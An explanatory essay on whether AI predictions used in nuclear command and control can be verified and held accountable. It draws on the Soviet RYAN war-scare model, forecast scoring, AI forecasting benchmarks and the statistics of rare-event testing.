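# Accountability and Verification of AI Predictions in Nuclear Decisions

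## How AI predictions enter nuclear decisions

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which a state's leaders learn of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and pass on their orders. Computers have been part of it since the Cold War. Nuclear-armed states are now considering machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They are mostly interested in using it before a decision, to read sensors, track an adversary's forces, judge the adversary's intentions and draw up options.

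The dispute over AI in nuclear decisions is about the predictions that reach leaders before they decide whether to launch. Critics object that nobody can check a model's output before leaders have to act on it, and that nobody is held accountable if it is wrong. Hardly anyone proposes letting a machine order a launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin (2025) calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep that decision.

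### From the sensor to the president

The retired Air Force general John Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control from NC3. Command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, including planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces. NC3 is the means of exercising that authority. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so.

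Missiles launched from silos in Russia take roughly half an hour to reach the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors within the first minute or two, and computers turn the signal into a track. Crews at the warning centres then have a few minutes to judge whether the track is real. Ground radars can detect the missiles only once they have climbed above the horizon, perhaps ten minutes into the flight. The United States requires both kinds of evidence to confirm an attack, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Because satellites measure heat and radars measure reflected radio waves, a single fault or unusual natural event is unlikely to cause a false warning in both. Meanwhile, commanders confer by telephone. If the warning looks serious, they bring in the president, who hears the assessment and the options and alone decides how to respond.

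Launch crews also need a few minutes to receive and carry out an order. That leaves the president roughly ten minutes, and much less if the missile comes from a submarine near the coast. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) puts the time for choosing a response at tens of minutes at best.

The time pressure comes from an option called "launch under attack", in which the president fires the land-based missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads can destroy them in their silos. Lin uses the more common term, launch on warning, and points out that if the warning is false, the launch starts the war. A state without vulnerable silos would not face that choice, so the damage a false warning can do depends on the state's forces as well as its software. In other scenarios, Shanahan notes, leaders may have days or weeks to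 decide.

In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside the data to see the mistake. The argument is a thought experiment and applies to a system that receives only the sensor feed, though that is a natural way to build one.

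### What a trained model is

A conventional program is a list of instructions that an engineer can in principle follow from input to output. A machine-learning model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Lin describes two phases. In training, the computer adjusts the parameters until the model captures the patterns in its data. In inference, the finished model applies those parameters to new data. For example, developers might train a model on thousands of infrared traces, each labelled "missile" or "not missile", until its classifications mostly match the labels, and then give it an unlabelled trace. No one wrote down the rule the model uses to classify that trace, and a person who opens the model's file will find only the parameters.

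Militaries use several sorts of AI model. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one sort often does not apply to another, and they would like to drop the word "AI" from debates about these models as far as possible. At least four sorts matter for nuclear decisions.

A sensor classifier puts a signal into a category, such as missile, aircraft or cloud. A forecasting model uses past data to estimate how likely a future event is. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can therefore draft a briefing or answer an analyst's question, but what it writes is sometimes fluent and false. An AI agent is software, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options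 ‘within seconds’* (2026) gives the example of running a scheduled search. An agent may take many steps, so an early error can affect every later one.

### Four kinds of prediction

"Prediction" here covers any output about what is, will be or would be the case, so a classifier's label for a radar track counts as a prediction even though the event has already happened. The subject of a prediction matters at least as much as the model that produces it.

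Detection is the simplest kind of prediction, for example that a launch has occurred. US warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and humans interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce the number of false missile tracks reaching the US Space Force. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude.

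A prediction of intent, such as "an attack is being prepared", goes further. Alice Saltini's 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, describes "predictive forecasting", in which a model would analyse troop movements, supply lines and other intelligence to warn of a threat before it emerges. Such data alone can't establish intent, because the same columns of trucks can mean an exercise, a bluff or a war. Agahi makes a similar point about launches. Detecting one is easier than deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context.

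AI can also be used to predict where nuclear forces are. Mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines are the forces most likely to survive a first strike, because they are hard to find. Shanahan worries about AI that finds them reliably. A state that can no longer count on hiding its retaliatory force has more reason to strike early, and its adversary may be tempted to try to disarm it. Accurate location predictions can therefore be destabilising, whereas the concern with detection is mainly error.

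The last kind of prediction is about consequences: "this option will lead to that response". General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, gave a simple example in November 2024. Trevithick reports him saying that if the president asked how to carry out a plan, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. Software that only checks which forces are available doesn't predict an enemy's behaviour, but software that ranks the options by how well they will work has to, at least implicitly.

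### What is in use, what is planned and what is secret

According to Lin, nobody outside government can say how any particular state uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures, though he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter neighbouring systems.

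The first half of that is hard to reconcile with what American officers had been saying. In March 2025 Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director at Air Force Global Strike Command, said that AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3, and imagined it choosing the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces. Cotton had said in October 2024 that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled "decision support tools", meaning software that informs a human who then decides. He told Congress in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has a similar view. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll said that AI will not replace humans in key decisions, but that it can flag signs of change long before an analyst would and run quick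 wargames for leaders. Those two uses are, or are close to, intent and consequence predictions.

Other projects are closely related to the nuclear system but not part of it. Agahi writes that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. The best-documented project is Agent Network, which the US defence department, now calling itself the Department of War, launched in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

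Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, are partners in Agent Network. Strategic Command is not a partner, and the announcement does not mention nuclear weapons, so it would be wrong to call Agent Network a nuclear system. But the European and Pacific commands watch Russian and Chinese forces, and someone weighing a nuclear risk could well be shown an assessment of those forces that agents helped to produce. An intelligence security official at the department, who does not work on the programme, told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

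A sister programme, Project Grant, is aimed at deterrence, which the Department of War wants to move from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That could describe software for predicting how an adversary will react, but it could also describe many other things.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" to American work on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although the cybersecurity of NC3 is one area of progress.

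Less is documented about the other four long-established nuclear powers. Saltini's study dates from late 2023 and drew on surveys of the literature from each country.

- Chinese official documents stress better strategic early warning and list command and decision-making among the main uses of military AI. Chinese experts write about predicting where an enemy will deploy nuclear weapons, but many consider the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions.
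- For Russia, Saltini cites experts and not official sources. They describe AI already at work in surveillance, in guarding mobile objects and patrol routes, and in day-to-day decision support, and some see a use for it in planning retaliation.
- French official sources see value in early warning and in evaluating courses of action, yet hardly discuss AI and nuclear weapons together.
- Britain wants AI for fusing data and for better-informed decisions. It has said almost nothing about how that relates to its nuclear forces, beyond a promise of human political control.

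All five states have a well-documented interest in AI, but there is little good documentation of its actual use in nuclear decisions. Some of the confusion comes from the word "AI". Saltini says that nuclear states have already integrated AI into NC3, but she mostly means older, rule-based software, which has little in common with a modern trained model.

### The case for selective use

Machine learning is, for Lin, just another way of programming a computer, and nuclear forces use computers everywhere. Auto-complete in a staff officer's word processor bothers nobody. Letting a model decide on a launch would be absurd. Most serious proposals lie in between, and Lin offers six conditions that make one less risky:

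1. The stakes are low and mistakes do little harm.
2. Commercial users are pursuing something similar, so there is experience to draw on.
3. Humans have enough time to review the output.
4. There is a clear ground truth, an independently established fact against which to score the output.
5. The rest of the system can carry on if the AI fails.
6. Some independent mechanism can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

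Lin concedes that there is no common scale for trading one condition against another, but the more conditions a use meets, the more sense it makes. Predicting which missile part will soon wear out does well on nearly all six. So does screening people who have access to weapons, if the software only flags cases for a human to examine. Used this way, AI might strengthen human control.

The four kinds of prediction fare worse. Detection has a reasonable ground truth because missile tests provide real launches, but the stakes are very high and there is very little time. Lin singles out judging intent as a poor fit for AI because it is subjective. Lin also prefers using AI for optimisation problems over recommending courses of action, which nearly rules out predicting consequences too.

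Shanahan takes a similarly balanced view. He thinks AI could steady a crisis by improving early warning, and he sees clear value and little risk in behind-the-scenes work such as weapon safety and warhead design. The strongest argument for decision support is that software might give the president more minutes to think by checking a warning or preparing options faster. It might also reduce mistakes by tired humans. Decision support should be compared with the existing arrangements, which were never free of error, as the 1979 alarm showed. But the minutes saved might not go to deliberation, since a faster system also lets everyone else act sooner.

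Shanahan worries most about AI influence that nobody notices. An error in one model can pass into others downstream. A language model might also help write an intelligence assessment that later informs nuclear planning, without any mention of the model's role. He wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options, because in a crisis there may be no time to ask whether AI was used.

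### The complaint

Promising to keep a human in charge does not remove this worry. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellites and radars and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader still makes the decision, but can base it only on what the system supplied, and people tend to defer to machines anyway. In Saltini's tabletop exercises, however, many participants went back to traditional systems instead of the AI, and leaders seemed more likely to trust its advice when it matched what they already believed. An exercise is very different from a real crisis, but the AI's influence seems to vary with the person and the prediction.

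Saltini also gives the complaint its shortest form: in strategic decision-making, AI predictions "would be neither accountable nor verifiable". Strictly speaking it is people who are accountable, so the objection has to be that no person or body answers for the prediction. "Verifiable" needs care too, since engineers verify a system against its specification, whereas the critics mean checking that a particular prediction is right. There is also a gap in the reasoning. A human analyst's estimate of an enemy's intentions is often impossible to check in time as well, and leaders rely on such estimates anyway, so the argument needs some reason to hold models to a stricter standard or to think that they do worse by the same one. Set out in steps, it runs:

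1. AI predictions shape nuclear decisions even when a human makes the decision.
2. Nobody can verify these predictions before leaders have to act on them.
3. Nobody can be made to answer for them when they are wrong.
4. Therefore leaders should not rely on them.

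## What it means to verify a prediction

The second step of the complaint is that nobody can verify AI predictions before leaders have to act on them. Whether that is true depends on what "verify" means. An engineer who calls a system verified could mean that the software meets its specification. Describing the same system, a tester could mean that the model was accurate on test data, a commander that it will be accurate in the field, and a president that its current prediction is right.

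In the earlier example of a classifier that labels infrared traces "missile" or "not missile", the specification requires the program to return a label within two seconds, attach a probability and never crash. Engineers who confirm that it does all this have verified it in the strict sense, but a program that labelled every trace "missile" would also pass, because the specification does not require the labels to be correct.

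Suppose developers test a classifier to detect missile launches on 10,000 recorded traces that they kept out of its training, and it gets 99% of them right. Those recordings all come from existing missiles seen by existing satellites. If an adversary builds a motor that burns cooler, or a new satellite views the Earth from a lower angle, the classifier may miss a launch or mistake sunlit cloud for a flame. Validation means checking that a system is fit for real conditions, and a good test score isn't enough to establish that.

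Even if the classifier is right about 999 of every 1,000 traces in the field, it may be wrong about the one on the screen.

A leader in a crisis wants to know whether an AI system's prediction about the current event is correct. Earlier testing can only give the leader a reason to trust the prediction, and that reason is weak if the event is unlike the test cases. Confirming the prediction requires separate evidence about the same event, such as a radar track.

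### Scoring forecasts

Probabilities are harder to verify than labels, which are easy to mark right or wrong. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the 70% may still have been correct, and a single case can't show whether it was. Over many cases, one can check whether the model is well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of p happen in about a share p of cases. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 70 of them.

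The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting and dates from 1950:

BS = (1/N) Σ(p_i − o_i)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p_i is the probability given to event i, and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Five invented forecasts show how it works:

| Event | Forecast p | Outcome o | (p − o)² |
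|---|---|---|---|
| State A tests a missile this month | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| States A and B hold talks | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| State B recalls its ambassador | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| State C calls up reservists | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| State C closes its airspace | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared errors add up to 0.59, so the score is 0.59 / 5 = 0.118. The ambassador prediction accounts for more than four-fifths of it, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

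The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes that an event has probability q but reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating and hedging both increase the expected penalty.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) measures accuracy and calibration separately, since a forecaster may be good at telling events from non-events and still be overconfident. Overconfidence matters to anyone who has to weigh a probability against the consequences of a mistake. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but unable to tell events from non-events. Two of the five invented events took place, so a forecaster who answered 0.4 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.24, but would have given no help in telling which two.

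A low Brier score means little on its own. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with a forecaster who knows only how often such events happen (the base rate). The comparison matters most for rare events. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, was tested on 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland and never predicted that violence would escalate. It was right in 115 cases (96%) but missed all five escalations, including Israel in October 2023. A simple regression on eleven numbers caught all five, though its published score implies that it also raised 17 false alarms.

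A prediction score is useful only if it covers many comparable cases with known outcomes, including some in which the event happened. No nuclear attack has happened since August 1945, so a program that had printed "0% chance of nuclear attack today" every day since the end of that month would have a perfect Brier score but no value as a warning system.

### Which predictions can be checked

Location predictions often meet these conditions. If a model predicts that a missile launcher is in a certain wood, analysts can check with another satellite pass or a reconnaissance flight. A navy can also test submarine-finding software on its own submarines, whose positions it knows, although an adversary's may be quieter.

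Ground radar can confirm or refute a detected missile launch within minutes, and soon afterwards the warheads have either landed or not. The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 proved false this way. Peacetime test flights and space launches also build up a record of how well a system detects launches. But verification can come too late for a president considering launch under attack, who can't wait to see whether warheads land and may have only a few minutes left to decide after the radar evidence arrives.

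Predictions of intent have a different problem, because acting on them changes what happens. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that an adversary will attack within a week, and the leader puts the country's forces on alert. If no attack comes, the alert may have deterred it, or none may have been planned. If an attack does come, the adversary may have planned it all along, or may have taken the alert for preparations to strike and decided to go first. Neither outcome shows what would have happened without the alert, which is what the model predicted.

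Leaders can test predictions of consequences only for the option they choose. A leader who picks one of four options learns something about how the adversary responds to that option, but nothing about how it would have responded to the other three.

Conflict can still be forecast. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests a model on 310 past cases from five countries at war. The model predicts whether deaths over the next two weeks will rise above 130% of their earlier level, which happened in 21% of the cases. These forecasts can be scored because wars produce a new death toll every two weeks and because no general changed a plan in response to the model's answer. A warning of nuclear attack that reaches the president has no such regular record to be scored against, and it may change what the president does.

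### RYAN

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, put into operation a computer model meant to compute the danger of nuclear attack. It was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report to the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model, and parts of the report became public in 2015. Much of what the board knew about VRYAN came from secret sources, so the details are less certain than the exact figures make them seem.

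The model reportedly held 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning committee contributed secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. The model combined all this into a single score, which expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

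The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at a score of 60, though they would have liked 70, and dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo, the committee of top party leaders, received monthly reports. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of that point. However, the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and could not tell how much it influenced the members' thinking. The board suspected that a number would appeal to them because nearly all had trained as engineers.

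The score measured the balance of power, and KGB analysts derived the prediction of an attack from it by assuming that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model may not have been far off about the balance. The board believed that an accurate model would have shown that the Soviet Union was highly vulnerable and, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the warheads it needed. Programmers could have checked the model's arithmetic and economists its inputs, but nobody had any cases on which to test whether American superiority would lead to an American attack.

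A worldwide intelligence collection effort, usually called RYAN, ran alongside the computer model. The KGB announced it internally in May 1981. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents documents about it from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Officers abroad had to watch blood banks, the heads of churches and banks, and places where leaders might take shelter. A KGB catalogue from 1984 lists 292 indicators of a coming attack, some of which concern the White House car park. The Stasi reported in 1986 that it had covered 226 of them "to varying degree".

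This catalogue worked differently from the computer model. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no weights or ranking in it, and no sign of how many indicators would have meant war. The documents mention attempts to process the indicators by computer, and software problems that apparently nobody solved.

The collectors' orders biased their reports toward alarm. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, officers were "required to report alarming information" even when they did not believe it. These reports then frightened Moscow, which demanded more. Sending an alarming report counted as doing the job, so a sceptical officer had little reason to leave it out. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, instead remembered regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. Both accounts may be accurate,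 but for different years. The monthly summaries in the Stasi collection start only in August 1986, and nobody has published one from the tense autumn of 1983.

It is hard to think of anything short of war that would have counted as a failed prediction by RYAN. When no attack came, a believer could attribute that to Soviet vigilance or American concealment. Soviet and East German agents inside NATO headquarters learned the details of the alliance's "crisis management" procedures, which NATO had designed to warn of an attack by the Soviet bloc. The two services concluded that NATO could also use the procedures to support an attack of its own. Several indicators in the catalogue, such as large troop flights, protective suits and new message formats for nuclear orders, also appeared in NATO's ordinary autumn exercises. If the computer's score had dropped below 40 and Moscow had struck first,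 nobody would ever have found out whether the Americans had been going to attack. RYAN continued into 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over.

The KGB could still have tested parts of it by counting how often each indicator appeared during exercises that ended without an attack, which would have given a rate of false alarms. Fischer finds only a passing reference to the possibility of wrong conclusions. But in August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived", and his East German counterpart Markus Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis.

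The United States had a counterpart, the Warsaw Pact Early Warning Indicator Project, but much about it remains secret. A modern model would learn its weights from data instead of taking them from a committee of experts, but that data would still include no surprise nuclear attacks.

### The same objection to human estimates

The war scare also produced a human estimate that was just as hard to check. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" with the United States. Six years later, after reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board decided that the evidence had never supported such a firm conclusion. The board thought the Soviet fear was real and that the analysts had explained away the facts that did not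 fit.

Even with one side's archives partly open, historians still disagree about what a handful of Soviet leaders believed. In documents that Schaefer and colleagues published, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov tells his East German colleague in 1981 that the Americans are preparing for war but are not willing to start one, then adds that he may be wrong. Fischer thinks Soviet leaders were nervous but well short of panic.

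It isn't true that only human estimates can be verified, but human analysts do have two advantages. People can question them, and analysts can build up a record on ordinary forecasts.

A president can ask an analyst what an estimate rests on, what would change it and who disagrees. In June 1984, the intelligence officer responsible for warning disagreed with the official estimate and wrote a memorandum that set out many of the worrying facts. The director of the CIA passed it to the president. The estimate stayed the same, so questioning does not guarantee a revision, but it did put the other view in front of the person who had to decide.

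For the most important questions, the advisory board recommended that analysts routinely write out every plausible explanation and weigh both the chance that it is correct and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought it more likely that Moscow was bluffing, but ignoring a genuine fear would have been far more dangerous than taking a bluff seriously. This method doesn't require a verified prediction, and it could be applied to a model's output as easily as to an analyst's.

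A language model can also answer questions at any length, but its answers can change for no good reason. An analyst who suddenly changed position would at least have to explain why. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which rewording or rerunning a crisis scenario changed models' decisions. In another experiment, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

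The other advantage is the track record. In 2010 the US government began funding a forecasting tournament on world events. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), one team's part of it involved over 9,000 participants and 600 questions. Research of this kind identified "superforecasters", people who are consistently among the most accurate. A good record on elections and ceasefires is evidence of sound judgement, though it doesn't verify an estimate about nuclear war. Only people who took part have such a record, and the analyst who briefs a president may not have one.

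### AI forecasters now have records too

Until recently language models clearly lost this comparison. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes Brier scores from a 2024 benchmark: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for the leading models. (The invented forecaster's 0.118 can't be compared with these, since the questions were different.)

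The gap has nearly closed since then. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

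In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest avoids this problem because people and bots compete in the same season, and its results are similar.

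Results on geopolitical questions are good but uneven. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 well calibrated on them even without access to news. Wang and colleagues gave AI agents 287 questions from nine fields, including geopolitics and politics, and limited them to material published before July 2026. The leading agents did about as well as the prediction market Polymarket on the 54 questions that had a price there. But the agents did worse on average than a constant answer of 0.5 on roughly a quarter of all 287 questions. Some had trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, or had followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong.

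The models may owe their skill to copying human forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters are given the current market price, and Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, human or machine, had reliably beaten it. In a secret military crisis, there would be no market price to copy. However, Wang's team hid the prediction markets from its agents, and they still matched the market prices. The test had only 54 questions, but the result is some evidence that the models do more than copy.

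### From ordinary questions to nuclear crises

The closest thing to a test in a real crisis comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) put 42 questions to five models at 11 moments in the war's first days, giving them only news published before each moment. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant answer of 0.5 earns 0.5, the models averaged 0.79 on economic effects, such as gas prices. They averaged only 0.67 on political signalling and whether military thresholds would be crossed, the topics closest to what a leader in a nuclear crisis would ask about.

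The day before the first strikes, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were asked whether Washington might put sanctions and diplomacy ahead of force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and rated diplomacy more likely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The bombing settled the question within a day, so predictions of intent can sometimes be scored when nobody acts on the predictions.

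The scores call for some caution because they use the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, which favours forecasters who round their beliefs to 0 or 1. Li and colleagues also point out that events that had not happened by their cutoff could still happen later, so a longer window would change some of the answers.

Extreme situations may reveal errors that don't show up in ordinary questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models can forecast worse when a series of numbers changes wildly. Models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about episodes of hyperinflation. Yet one model, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform might end the inflation and then gave central estimates about seven million times too high. Forecasting prices is very different from forecasting missile launches,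 but this model had relevant knowledge that its probabilities did not reflect.

A nuclear crisis differs from the benchmarks in other ways. Benchmark questions rest on public information, and nobody stages events to mislead the forecaster, whereas an adversary in a crisis hides its preparations and may fake others. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far tend to be short-term, though this matters less here because crisis forecasts are short-term too. The most important difference is that a crisis forecast can lead a government to put its forces on alert.

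Most of these limits apply to superforecasters as much as to machines. A strong record on ordinary questions is a reason to listen to either, but it does not verify either one's estimate that an attack is coming. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that using the forecasts is now the harder problem. A leader who hears there is a 30% chance of attack still needs to know why, and what would raise or lower it. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and a year earlier had thought that models could not compete with the best humans.

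## Why rare events defeat statistical testing

Testers can use peacetime launches to measure how well a system detects missiles. But attacks are so rare that most alarms from an excellent detector can still be false, and proving that the detector is excellent can take more time than anyone has.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. One morning the alarm goes off. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that it is real:

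P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

= (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

For every attack there are roughly a million ordinary days, and the detector produces about 100 false alarms on those days. So about 1% of its alarms indicate a real attack.

Two detectors of this quality with fully independent errors would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. Alarms from both on the same day would mean an attack about 99% of the time. This is the statistical case for dual phenomenology, the American rule that satellites and radars must both confirm an attack.

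But suppose that the data from both sensors pass through one AI layer, and that a tenth of each detector's false alarms now strike both at once because they arise in that layer. The figure drops to about 9%. The table shows the expected counts over a billion days:

| Arrangement | Attacks that raise the alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
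| Two independent detectors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two detectors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 980 | 10,008 | 9% |

One detector's alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900 (the detection rate of 0.99 divided by the false alarm rate of 0.0001). An alarm from a second, independent detector multiplies them by 9,900 again, but if the second detector shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms, its alarm multiplies them by only about ten. Better sensors would hardly change that, because nearly all the remaining joint false alarms come from the shared layer.

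The answer also depends on the one-in-a-million starting figure, which nobody knows. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, a single detector's alarm would mean an attack about 91% of the time. The starting figure is a judgement about the adversary's intentions, which is the hardest kind of prediction to check. A model that overestimated the adversary's hostility would make every sensor alarm look more credible.

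### How long a clean record has to be

All these results take the detector's error rates for granted. To establish them by testing, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a system has a chance p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

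(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

To show that a detector raises false alarms on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, testers therefore need 30,000 days without a false alarm. That is about 82 years, slightly longer than nuclear weapons have existed. A detector that only just met the standard would average three false alarms in that time, so it would almost certainly fail the test. If a detector raised one false alarm, testers would need about 47,000 days in all, or 130 years. Showing that two detectors give joint false alarms on fewer than 1 in 100,000 days, the rate in the shared-layer example, would take 821 years.

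Counting hours instead of days doesn't help. It gives 24 times as many trials, but the acceptable failure rate per trial is 24 times smaller.

Missed attacks are a bigger problem. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would have to see it catch about 300 in a row, but no country has ever come under nuclear missile attack.

### The classic results on software

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning, with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average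 of 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to one experimental program and calculated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in test data from a real command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

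They also calculated that, after any period without a failure, someone who started with no opinion about the software should see an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify an even bet on another thousand, but very little confidence in a million unless the person already had good reasons to trust the software.

One remedy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output, but this relies on the versions failing independently, which testing can't establish. If they do fail independently, and each of three versions fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint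 failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and assume a joint failure rate roughly a thousand times too low.

In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen without any contact between the teams, because some inputs are harder than others and everyone tends to get those wrong. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting between versions still adds some reliability.

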